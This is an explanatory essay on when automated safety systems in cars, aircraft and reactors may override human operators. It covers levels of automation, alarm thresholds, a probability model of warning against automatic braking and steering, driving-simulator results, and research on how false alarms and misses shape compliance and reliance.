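# When automated systems may override human decisions in safety-critical control

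## What it means for a machine to override a person

An automatic system overrides a person when it acts, or blocks an action, without the consent of the person in control. Some combat aircraft have an automatic ground collision avoidance system that can do this. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, explains that the computer gives the pilot a "pull-up" warning when it predicts a collision with the terrain. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing further. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre.

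Other machines have similar powers. Many cars brake on their own when a crash looks close, nuclear reactors shut down when certain measurements leave their safe range, and the flight computers of some airliners limit what the pilot can make the aircraft do. Engineers build these systems because people sometimes notice a danger too late or misread it. But they can also act when there is no danger, and then the person has to cope with the machine's mistake. How much authority the machine should have depends largely on how often each kind of failure happens and how much harm it does.

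Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish between drivers who fail to take an action the situation requires and drivers who take one it rules out. If a distracted driver doesn't brake when the car ahead slows sharply, the machine can brake instead. The case is harder when a driver steers into the next lane without seeing a faster car approaching from behind, because the machine has to stop the driver from doing something they chose to do.

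### Forms of authority

The mildest form of authority is a warning, where the machine signals a danger and the person decides what to do. A command goes further, because the machine also picks the manoeuvre, although a person still has to carry it out. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners gives commands. To avoid a mid-air collision, it works out whether the aircraft should climb or descend and displays the instruction, but as Inagaki points out, it cannot fly the manoeuvre. Warnings and commands are both forms of support by warning, which leaves the action to the person, whereas in support by action the machine carries it out.

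When a machine supports a person by acting, it can leave that person more or less power. It may announce what it is about to do and allow a short time for a veto. Whether this is an override depends on the person. A driver who heard the announcement and did not object has more or less agreed, but a driver who was asleep has not, and the machine may be unable to detect the difference.

A machine may also act at once but let the person stop, reverse or disconnect the intervention. Inagaki and Sheridan give the example of a steering wheel that stiffens when the driver begins an unsafe lane change. They call this soft protection because the driver can still turn the wheel by pushing harder. Under hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while.

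Engineers often describe such arrangements with a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes in time. From level 7 upward the computer acts without asking. It always reports what it did at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and reports at its own discretion at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person. Inagaki and two colleagues later added a level 6.5 for emergencies that leave no time for a veto. At this level the computer announces an action and immediately carries it out. The announcement is meant to avoid surprising the person.

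| Form of authority | What the person can still do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Choose a response, or ignore the signal | 4 |
| Command | Carry out the manoeuvre, or fail to | 4 |
| Action unless vetoed | Stop the action before it starts | 6 |
| Action open to countermand | Stop or reverse the action once it has started | 6.5 and above |
| Action with no countermand | Nothing until the machine lets go | 6.5 and above |

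The scale fits these cases only roughly. A suggestion that a pilot may ignore and a command that the rules oblige a pilot to follow are both level 4, because the scale records what the computer does and not what the person's employer or the law requires. It also does not record whether the person can stop an action already under way. Soft and hard protection can therefore have the same level, although the difference matters a great deal to a driver when the machine is wrong.

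A single number also cannot describe a system that automates some functions more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. The enhanced ground proximity warning system in airliners, for instance, automatically collects the aircraft's position and height, compares the path ahead with a terrain database and raises an alert, but it has no authority over the controls. The fighter's collision avoidance system also predicts an impact and warns the pilot, but it differs greatly in the last function because it can carry out the avoiding action itself.

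### The time budget

A warning helps only if there is enough time before the accident for the machine to detect the danger, the person to understand the warning and respond, and the manoeuvre to take effect. With support by action, the machine starts the manoeuvre itself, so it doesn't have to wait for the person to understand and respond.

The time a person has to respond to a warning depends on the vehicle. According to Inagaki, a TCAS command comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other, and pilots should respond within 5 seconds. The ground proximity system gives its most urgent alert 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before the crash, and the driver, unlike an airline pilot, has probably never trained to respond to one.

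A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead, the car travels about 42 metres before it begins to slow. If the brakes then slow it by 6 metres per second every second, it needs another 64 metres to stop, or 106 metres in all, so it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. An automatic brake with a total delay of 0.3 seconds would stop the same car in about 73 metres, 27 metres before the obstacle.

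Those 27 metres give the machine about one second to wait for the driver to brake. But this driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, so the machine must act before it can detect whether the driver was about to respond. It will therefore override attentive drivers along with distracted ones.

Inagaki's braking example shows how the levels of automation differ in the time they give the driver to respond. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set gap to the car in front, can brake only gently. When the car in front brakes harder than the cruise control can match, a level 4 design sounds an alert and leaves the braking to the driver. A level 6 design sounds the alert, waits for a set time and then brakes if the driver has not. A level 6.5 design sounds the alert and brakes at the same time. In computer simulations, the level 4 design led to significantly more accidents than either of the others. The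 simulations used a model of how a driver's attention fades during a long, quiet drive, so the result applies most to drivers who have stopped watching the road.

### Misses, false activations and the threshold

An automated system can be wrong about whether a danger is real, because its sensors give imperfect evidence. The designer has to choose a threshold, the level of evidence or danger at which the system warns or acts. A miss is a failure to respond to a real danger. A false alarm is an unnecessary warning, and a false activation is an unnecessary automatic action.

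In a simplified example, a car's computer scores each thing its sensors detect ahead from 0 to 100, with higher scores for things that appear more dangerous. Most harmless things, such as a metal sign above the road, score around 30, and most real dangers score around 70, but the scores in each group spread widely enough to overlap in the middle. The car brakes for anything that scores above a set threshold.

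Suppose there are 100 harmless dots and 10 dangerous ones. A line at 50 might miss 1 danger and brake for 5 harmless things. Slide it to 60 and the false activations drop to 1, but the car now misses 3 dangers. Slide it to 40 and it catches all 10 dangers while braking 15 times for nothing. While the piles overlap, a designer who moves the line can only exchange one error for the other. (On a real road the harmless dots outnumber the dangerous ones by far more than ten to one, so even a small rate of false activation adds up.)

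Better sensors make it easier to tell dangerous situations from safe ones. Waiting also helps, because the evidence usually becomes clearer as the car gets closer, but Inagaki and Sheridan note that a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. An automatic brake can wait longer than a warning can, and so can act on better evidence. However, an override at the last moment leaves the driver very little time to countermand it if it is wrong.

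The right threshold for warning or braking depends on how much harm each error would do. An unneeded warning annoys drivers and may make them distrust the system, while unneeded emergency braking may get the car hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan observe that engineers tend to be cautious and accept more false alarms to have fewer misses. They add that no single threshold will satisfy all drivers, because drivers differ in skill and in how they perceive risk.

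A nuisance activation occurs when a system works as designed but acts when it need not have, usually because it acts earlier than the person would. An erroneous activation comes from a fault, such as a bad sensor or a wrong database entry. The two need different remedies. Raising the threshold for activation reduces nuisance activations but does little about a sensor stuck at its maximum reading.

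### The dispute over final authority

Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA, is associated with the view that the person should always be able to overrule the machine, an approach he called human-centred automation. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) was partly a response to accidents that arose from the interaction between pilots and their automation. In some of them, such as the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore, the automation had worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. According to NASA's abstract of the report, the goal is to make automation as useful to pilots as possible without compromising human authority.

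The case for human authority is both moral and practical. Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls Billings's argument that the human controller must have full authority because we will ultimately hold the controller responsible. Billings also reports that crashes of airworthy, controlled aircraft into terrain fell sharply after airliners began to carry ground proximity warnings in 1975. Those devices only gave warnings, so a machine can evidently prevent many deaths without taking over the controls when there is time to respond.

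The principle also has a counterpart in law. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and Inagaki and Sheridan remark that a strict reading would forbid a car from braking by itself. Xu (2026) extends the principle beyond aviation in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, asking that people keep ultimate authority over AI systems even when those systems work as partners.

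The objection is that final authority is little use to someone who cannot exercise it. A pilot who has lost consciousness cannot respond to a warning, and a driver may miss a danger or misunderstand it. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that even a person who understands the situation perfectly may run out of time, and they doubt that it is wise to blame that person just because the design gave them full authority. Billings wanted authority to match responsibility, but Inagaki and Sheridan reply that neither should exceed what a person can do. The machine can also be mistaken, and the objection does not show that it will be mistaken less often than the person.

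Inagaki's analysis of engine failure during takeoff suggests that whether the pilot or the automation should decide can change within seconds. Pilots abort the takeoff if an engine fails below a decision speed, V1, and continue once the aircraft has reached that speed, because it could overrun the runway if they tried to stop. Inagaki compared the expected loss when an automatic system decides with the loss when a pilot decides, allowing for false engine alerts and pilot hesitation. When the alert comes far below V1, the pilot does at least as well as the automation, even with human delay and error. Closer to V1, either may do better. When the alert comes so late that neither could begin to stop the aircraft before V1, the automation does at least as well as the pilot.

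This also gives some support to human authority. In the last of those situations, the automation's mathematical advantage disappears if the cockpit displays a plain "Go" or "Abort" instead of only reporting an engine failure. In a flight simulator, the display helped pilots decide correctly, but there were still some overruns when pilots had full authority and none when the computer could take over.

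In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a difficulty for both camps. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves people with the hardest cases and takes away the routine work that would have kept them in practice. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators had great responsibility and hardly anything to do. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people in a simulated control task recovered less well from an automation failure if the automation had taken over carrying out the task.

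Even a device that only warns can have some of this effect. Billings describes cockpit alerts that were meant as a second line of defence but became the first after years of dependable service. Inagaki reports an experiment in which twenty students drove with adaptive cruise control and had to brake themselves when the car in front slowed too sharply for the system to handle. They had no alert in the first three trials, then an alert each time they had to brake in the next seven. On the eleventh trial the car in front braked hard without an alert, and the students were significantly late to respond. They had full authority over the brakes throughout, but had come to depend on the alert to know when to use them.

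## Warning or acting: a probability model and its driving-simulator tests

Inagaki and Sheridan built a small probability model to compare a car that only warns the driver with one that acts. They applied it to both driver errors they distinguish: failing to brake (case alpha) and starting an unsafe lane change (case beta).

### Case alpha: the driver fails to brake

The computer in the model first judges whether the traffic is unsafe (U) or safe (S). If it judges the traffic unsafe, it checks whether the driver is already braking (A, for action) or not (NA). Letters in quotation marks stand for the computer's judgements, and letters without them for what is true. P("U"|U) is therefore the probability that the computer judges unsafe traffic to be unsafe, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it judges safe traffic to be unsafe. The computer intervenes only when it concludes both "U" and "NA".

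In a real emergency with an inactive driver, the computer has to get both judgements right. If the two go wrong independently of each other, the chance of this is the product of the two separate chances. An automatic brake then prevents the accident. A warning prevents it only if the driver also responds:

Acting: P(accident prevented | U, NA) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Warning: P(accident prevented | U, NA) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver responds | warning)

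The formulas differ only in the last factor, so if drivers respond to 70% of warnings, the warning prevents 70% as many accidents as the automatic brake.

The computer can also intervene when it should not. Inagaki and Sheridan call an intervention unnecessary if the emergency is real but the driver is already braking, and inappropriate if the traffic is safe:

P(unnecessary support | U, A) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A)

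P(inappropriate support | S, NA) = P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

These probabilities are the same whether the car warns or acts, because the same computer assesses the situation in the same way, but the consequences differ. A warning may confuse a driver who is already braking, whereas automatic braking may just feel a bit stronger than expected. This error should be rare, since a car can easily detect whether its driver is braking. An intervention in safe traffic is more serious, especially if the car brakes when another is close behind.

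### The base-rate problem

The model contains no measured values, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that the computer recognises 95% of real emergencies, that it correctly identifies an inactive driver 98% of the time, and that drivers respond to 70% of warnings. Acting then prevents 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, of the accidents that would otherwise happen, and warning prevents 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70, or about 65%.

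The computer also mistakes safe traffic for an emergency once in every 1,000 safe episodes. An episode is any occasion on which the computer has to judge the traffic, such as when the car comes up behind a slower one. Real emergencies are rare, and in this example only one episode in 100,000 is an emergency in which the driver does nothing.

Over 100,000 episodes, the computer will make an average of 0.93 correct interventions and about 98 false ones (99,999 safe episodes × 0.001 × 0.98), so only about one intervention in 106 is correct. A driver with 50 episodes a day would get a false intervention about every three weeks, and would need an intervention about every five and a half years.

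This is the base-rate problem. When a danger is very rare, even a small error rate in safe situations produces many more false interventions than correct ones. Recognising more emergencies hardly helps, because there are so few of them. For half the interventions to be correct, engineers would have to cut the error rate in safe traffic from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 105,000.

### When acting is worth its false activations

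The car may still be right to brake, because a crash can do far more harm than unneeded braking. Inagaki and Sheridan compare the consequences only in words, but their formulas lead to a simple condition on how harmful each one is.

Over the same 100,000 episodes, acting prevents about 0.28 more accidents than warning does. In exchange, the car brakes for no reason 98 times where it would otherwise have sounded an alarm for no reason. Acting has the lower expected cost if

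0.28 × (cost of a crash) > 98 × (cost of a false braking − cost of a false warning)

Acting is therefore better than warning only if a crash does more than about 350 times as much harm as a false braking adds over a false warning. Suppose false warnings did no harm, and false braking did harm only by causing rear-end collisions as bad as the crash the system is meant to prevent. Acting would then be better as long as fewer than one false braking in 350 caused such a collision.

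The general form shows where the 350 comes from:

minimum cost ratio = [P(S) / P(U)] × [P("U"|S) / P("U"|U)] ÷ [1 − P(driver responds | warning)]

The choice between acting and warning depends heavily on how often drivers respond to warnings, but not on the accuracy of the check on the driver, which cancels out. If drivers responded to 95% of warnings, a crash would have to do about 2,100 times the extra harm of a false braking to justify acting, because acting would prevent few accidents that a warning would not. If they responded to only 30%, the ratio would fall to about 150. The case for acting is therefore weaker with a well-trained operator who has time to respond than with an ordinary driver who has two seconds. The required ratio also rises tenfold when the base rate drops tenfold, and falls tenfold when false interventions do.

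This calculation gives both designs the same error rates, which is probably unfair to the automatic brake, since it can wait longer for better evidence. If waiting halved the brake's false activations to 49 without reducing the number of accidents it prevented, and the warning still produced 98 false alarms, automatic braking would be the better choice however harmful a crash was, as long as a false activation did no more than twice the harm of a false alarm. But waiting can also leave too little road to stop in, and the model has no term for correct braking that comes too late.

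### Case beta: the driver starts an unsafe lane change

For a lane change, the computer makes its judgements in the opposite order. It first tries to detect that the driver is about to change lanes, then checks whether the next lane is clear. Detecting an upcoming lane change is harder than detecting a foot on the brake, because the computer has to infer the driver's intention.

Mirror checks provide some evidence that a driver intends to change lanes. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes a simulator study in which drivers of a large truck began to look in the side mirror much more often about ten seconds before changing lanes. The researchers used the number of glances to estimate how strongly a driver intended to move over. But a driver may look in the mirror several times and stay in lane, so the chance of detecting an intention that isn't there, P("A"|NA), may be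 far from negligible.

The car can respond with a warning, with soft protection (a stiffer steering wheel) or with hard protection (cancelled steering). If the driver really is changing lanes and the next lane really is unsafe, the formulas are:

Hard protection: P(accident prevented | A, U) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Soft protection: P(accident prevented | A, U) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up | resistance)

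Warning: P(accident prevented | A, U) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up | warning)

Hard protection can't do worse than soft protection or a warning, because it doesn't depend on persuading the driver. Soft protection beats a warning if drivers are more likely to heed it, which can be determined only by experiment.

If the lane is actually clear, all three designs intervene wrongly with the same probability, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). A false warning is a nuisance, false soft protection makes the driver use some extra effort, and false hard protection prevents a lane change that the driver was entitled to make. Usually the driver then just waits longer behind a slow truck. But Inagaki (2018), in the Japanese explainer *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), gives the example of a full petrol tanker that brakes suddenly just ahead. If even full braking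 would not prevent a collision, the driver's best chance may be to swerve, but hard protection would keep the car in its lane. Inagaki considers hard protection effective if someone can guarantee that the machine's judgement is never deficient or mistaken.

When the driver does not intend to change lanes, a warning becomes more of a nuisance than a silent block on the steering. The computer may still misread a few mirror checks as intent to change lanes and intervene, with probability P("A"|NA) × P("U"|U) if a car is approaching in the next lane. The driver will hear a warning but may not notice a silent block, which can be felt only by turning the wheel. Inagaki and Sheridan observe that this advantage disappears if the car sounds an alert to announce the block.

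### What happened in the simulator

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, tested both cases in a moving-base driving simulator, comparing an auditory warning, an automatic action and no support. Both kinds of support prevented accidents, but how well drivers accepted them depended on the situation. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) appears to be an early report of the same experiment and gives the numbers.

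Ten students aged 21 to 24 drove at about 80 km/h on a simulated two-lane expressway. To simulate distraction, the researchers had them do mental arithmetic, with a new sum read out every three seconds. The simulator played no engine noise from other cars, so the students could detect them only by sight. Everyone drove without support first. Half then drove with warnings and afterwards with automatic action, and the other half had the two in reverse order.

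In the lane-change scenario, roadworks closed the student's lane, and at two of the closures a faster car was in the blind spot just as the student was likely to move over. The automatic system cancelled the student's steering and kept the car in its lane, which is hard protection. In the braking scenario, a fast car cut in ahead and immediately braked hard behind a slower vehicle, and the automatic system applied the brakes.

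A second experiment tested soft protection instead of hard. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared a stiffer steering wheel with an auditory warning. Itoh reports the crash counts for four lane-change situations, with ten drives in each.

| Crashes in the simulator | No support | Warning | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change, hard protection (Inagaki and Itoh) | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
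| Car cuts in and brakes (Inagaki and Itoh) | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Lane change, soft protection (Itoh) | 18 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The braking results fit the model, but the lane-change results with hard protection fit it less well. Inagaki and Sheridan note that the computer made no errors in reading the traffic or the driver in these experiments. Their model predicts that hard protection prevents every accident when there are no such errors, yet there were three crashes. Inagaki and Itoh do not explain them. The model assumes that a correct intervention always works, but in a simulator, as on a road, the car may have moved too far by the time the intervention takes effect.

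Inagaki and Sheridan later summarised the research by saying that warnings were less effective than action in both cases when drivers disregarded them. The early counts don't show this for lane changes, where there was one crash with the warning and three with hard protection. With ten drivers, that difference is too small to favour either. Both the warning and hard protection did significantly better than no support.

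The difference was clearer in the drivers' opinions. After each kind of drive, they rated the support's effectiveness and acceptability on a ten-point scale. In the braking scenario, they rated warnings and automatic braking similarly on both. In the lane-change scenario, they considered warnings and hard protection about equally effective but found hard protection significantly less acceptable. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that automatic action was preferable for braking and a warning for the lane change.

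Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that forbids what they want to do. In *Smart Collaboration between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, Inagaki (2008) treats these as two types of authority. He sees no serious objection to the first and expects the second to be controversial.

Surprise is another possible explanation for the drivers' dislike. Inagaki and colleagues concluded in 2007 that drivers accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them. A driver who turns the wheel while the car goes straight on is likely to be surprised, and is also prevented from turning. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot show which one the drivers disliked. The difference matters to a designer because an announcement could reduce the surprise, but the driver would still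 be prevented from turning.

Soft protection would partly address both complaints, and Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, notes that drivers sometimes prefer it. It was also quite effective. In the most dangerous of the four situations, all ten drives without support ended in a crash, compared with four with the warning and none with the stiffer wheel. But in another situation, with one car hidden in the blind spot and a second visible farther back in the mirror, one driver crashed despite the resistance. The system was correctly responding to the hidden car, but Itoh thinks the driver attributed the resistance to the visible one, reasonably judged that car to be no threat, and pushed through.

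The computer never raised a false alarm or blocked a safe lane change, so these experiments measured only the benefits in the model. They did not test whether 98 false activations would annoy drivers. Drivers had only seen automatic braking work correctly when they rated its acceptability.

### Testing the assumptions

The model multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the errors are independent. That assumption seems reasonable for braking, where one sensor monitors the road and another the pedal. It is more doubtful for lane changes, because heavy traffic may make a driver check the mirror repeatedly without intending to move, and it also puts more cars in the next lane for the computer to misjudge.

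Suppose the computer wrongly infers an intention to change lanes 1% of the time, and wrongly judges the next lane unsafe 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 judgements. If both errors occur only in the busiest tenth of traffic, each has a rate of 10% there, and they coincide once in 1,000 judgements overall. Inagaki and Sheridan call such a coincidence negligible, but they state that this assumes the errors are independent.

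The response rate also varies with how much time the warning leaves, and false alarms can lower it. Even when a pilot responds, the response may not prevent an accident. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilot immediately pulled up and applied maximum thrust. But the speed brakes, panels that slow an aircraft and help it descend, were still extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. In the model, this pilot counts as having responded to the warning. Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the speed brakes could have prevented the crash and would have served the pilot's intention, since hardly anyone would want full thrust and speed brakes together.

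The third assumption is that one threshold works for all drivers. Itoh describes an experiment with 20 drivers that compared two forward-collision warnings. One used a formula based on stopping distance. The other sounded at the point where each driver usually began to brake. When the car ahead braked hardest and the drivers were distracted, there were 10 crashes in 200 trials without a warning, 3 with the personal threshold and none with the formula.

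On those figures the formula is safer, but drivers who used it braked earlier than they would have on their own. Itoh suspects that they had stopped judging the danger for themselves and were braking whenever the alarm sounded, which would put them at risk if it failed. With the personal threshold, drivers braked at about the same time as they did without a warning, which suggests that they were still watching the road. So changing the threshold can alter the driver's behaviour as well as the machine's error rates, and the model treats the two as separate.

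The model also treats the number of emergencies as fixed. Regulators in Japan worried that drivers would pay less attention if a car could brake for them, and for a time allowed automatic emergency braking only to reduce the damage from a collision, not to avoid one. In the illustrative example, about 35% of emergencies end in a crash when the car warns the driver and 7% when it brakes automatically, so drivers would have to get into five times as many emergencies before automatic braking led to as many crashes as the warning.

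In his 2011 paper, Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on an emergency brake in this way. They rarely see it work, and it acts for only a few seconds, which is no use to someone who wants to relax or do something else. He contrasts it with adaptive cruise control, which drivers can observe every day and which frees their attention. He argues from how the systems work and offers no measurements, but his argument gives a reason to expect drivers to be less complacent about a rare override than about everyday automation.

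### Later tests with hazards the machine could not detect

Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, examined some of these problems in three further simulator experiments with 130 drivers in all. The first compared soft with hard protection when the system could not detect some of the dangers. In one scenario, a fast car approached from too far back for the system to detect. In another, the driver or the system abandoned a lane change to avoid a car in the blind spot, and then the car ahead suddenly stopped. This resembles the situation with Inagaki's tanker.

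Hard protection had no advantage here. Muslim and Itoh counted 43 collisions in 96 cases with hard protection and 39 in 96 with soft protection. They attribute the high number of collisions to drivers overestimating what the system could do.

In the second experiment, the researchers extended the system's detection range to cover all the test hazards. Without support, 27 of 40 dangerous lane changes ended in a collision. Soft protection reduced this to 10 and hard protection to none. The ranking predicted by the model therefore appeared in this experiment but not in the first, where the system often could not detect the danger. The experiments used different drivers and somewhat different hazards, so they are only loosely comparable. The simulator also favoured the system, because drivers could not see into the blind spot even by turning their heads.

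The second experiment included an adaptive design that switched between soft and hard protection. It stiffened the wheel when the driver could have seen the other car, and took over the steering only when that car was in the blind spot. With 5 collisions in 40 cases, it was less safe than using hard protection throughout, but drivers trusted it more. Muslim and Itoh regard this as a reasonable balance between safety and trust, though a designer who cared only about collisions would choose hard protection on these results.

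The third experiment followed 42 drivers over four sessions in a month. They drove without support in the first session and with the adaptive system in the other three. Before the last two, they had practical training in how to work with the system. Each session included 168 dangerous lane changes across the group. Collisions fell from 77 without support to 26 on first use of the system, then to 8 and finally to none.

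The system was the same in the last three sessions, so the improvement from 26 collisions to none must have come from the drivers. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed response rate. Training may not explain all of the improvement, since the drivers met the same four kinds of hazard each time and there was no untrained group for comparison. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021), a month-long study of the same design, likewise found that drivers' trust in the system and understanding of it improved with further experience and training. Few car buyers receive similar preparation, so the 26 collisions on first use are probably a better guide to ordinary drivers than the final zero.

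## How people respond to false alarms and misses

In the probability model, drivers respond to warnings at a fixed rate, but people change how they use a machine as they learn from its errors. A driver may ignore a warning after hearing twenty false alarms, or start to watch the road more closely after the car once fails to warn of a real danger.

### Compliance and reliance

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance means not acting, or not checking, while it is silent. A driver complies with a collision warning by braking when it sounds, and relies on it by looking away from the road because it is silent.

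If people's responses to alarms are separate from their responses to silence, false alarms and misses should harm performance in different ways. After false alarms, people learn that an alarm may mean nothing, so they respond more slowly or stop responding (the cry-wolf effect). After misses, they learn that silence may not mean safety, so they spend more time checking for themselves and have less attention for other work.

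Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, makes the prediction more exact with an example of 100 situations, 40 of them dangerous. A detector sounds an alarm in 32 of the dangerous situations and 24 of the 60 harmless ones. Of its 56 alarms, 57% are true, and it is correctly silent in 82% of the other 44 situations. In Meyer's analysis, a sensible person's compliance should depend only on the 57% figure and their reliance only on the 82% figure.

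Real danger is rare outside the laboratory, so most alarms may be false, while the system is nearly always right when no alarm sounds. People therefore have far more opportunity to learn to distrust the alarm than its silence.

### An experiment with two kinds of unreliable aid

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the prediction on 32 students at the University of Illinois. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. The researchers asked them to treat both tasks as equally important.

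One group had no help with the gauge. For the other three, a recorded voice announced failures. Each student completed 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. The voice was always right for one group. For another, it announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and for the last, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both unreliable aids were therefore right in 60% of trials. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

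| Aid | True alarms, as a share of all alarms | Correct silences, as a share of all silences | Accuracy in detecting failures (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The accuracy measure, d′, shows how well people could tell failures from normal readings, with zero meaning guesswork. Students whose aid gave false alarms did significantly worse in both accuracy and speed than those with no aid. Students whose aid missed failures did about as well as those with no aid.

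False alarms reduced compliance. Students who had learned to expect them took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. They still accepted 93% of true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge first rather than ignoring the voice. Misses did not reduce compliance, and students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds.

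The joystick task measured reliance, since students who check the gauge while the aid is silent track the target less well. Before any alarm or failure, the average tracking error was 182 with the miss-prone aid, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none, as Meyer's distinction predicts. But the error was 243 with the aid prone to false alarms, even though that aid never missed a failure and so its silence could be trusted. False alarms had apparently reduced reliance as well as compliance.

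The students' reliance on the aid fell in how they divided their attention rather than in their answers. When the aid was correctly silent, those used to false alarms agreed with it 92% of the time, almost the same as the 93% with the perfect aid. Eye-tracking data from a drone simulation give some support to this interpretation. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues report in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* that frequent false alarms drew pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

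Dixon and colleagues suggest several explanations. The alarms may have interrupted the students more often. The students may also have looked at the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alarm quickly. Or they may have come to regard the whole aid as unreliable, without distinguishing between its errors, because a false alarm is obvious at once and a miss may go unnoticed.

The experiment had only eight students in each group, too few to show which kind of error hurt tracking more. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant. The false alarms were also frequent, averaging one every 75 seconds.

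Other experiments conflict on which error does more harm. Schuler describes one by Gérard and Manzey in which people followed about 25% fewer alarms without checking when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%. A smaller fall in the share of correct silences, from 98% to 93%, reduced reliance by the same amount, so these participants were more sensitive to misses. In another, by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots performed better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made both errors equally often.

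*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, a later paper by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. Schuler lists it among the studies in which false alarms affected more than compliance. Schuler's own analysis combined results from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. People more often followed alarms without checking as the share of true alarms rose, and they trusted silence more as the share of correct silences rose. The two effects did not differ significantly in strength.

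The cry-wolf effect also depends on whether people can check an alarm. Schuler summarises a series of experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ignored many alarms when most were false and they could not verify them. They ignored far fewer when they could look at further information, although a heavier workload made them ignore alarms again. A driver with two seconds to respond has hardly any time to check, so the effect may be strongest for the most urgent warnings.

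### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon tried to estimate how accurate a diagnostic aid must be to be worth having, using 35 results from 20 studies that compared people using an aid with people doing the same task alone. Schuler reports that the benefit shrank as the aid became less reliable and disappeared at about 70% accuracy. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it.

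The gauge experiment shows how a bad aid can do harm even when people are free to ignore it. Students accepted 35% of the false alarms, and checking the alarms took time even when they reached the right answer. Both aids were only 60% accurate. Neither improved on having no aid and one was clearly worse, which is consistent with the estimate.

The 70% figure is an average over very different tasks. Reliability explained only 41% of the variation between results, so some aids that are less than 70% reliable may help and some that are more reliable may not. The figure is also a poor guide to systems that look for rare dangers. If one situation in 100,000 is dangerous, a device that never sounds an alarm is right 99.999% of the time but useless. Designers need to know separately how often an alarm is true and how often silence is correct.

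### Errors that look easy to avoid

People may judge an automated system's error by how easily they could have avoided it themselves. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) had people look for targets with an automated aid, and varied whether the aid failed on easy or difficult cases. Müller (2025) reports in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* that people distrusted the aid and underestimated its reliability when it failed on cases that looked easy. Easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects on trust. This is evidence against the idea that false alarms are inherently more damaging than misses, and fits the suggestion that false alarms usually do more harm because people notice them more.

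Müller investigated a related question for self-driving trains. In each of three experiments, 33 new participants, none of them railway experts, watched 48 sequences of ten images showing people on or near railway tracks. Red ellipses marked everyone an AI system had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed the ellipses by hand to control the errors. Participants rated each sequence from 0 to 100 and explained their rating.

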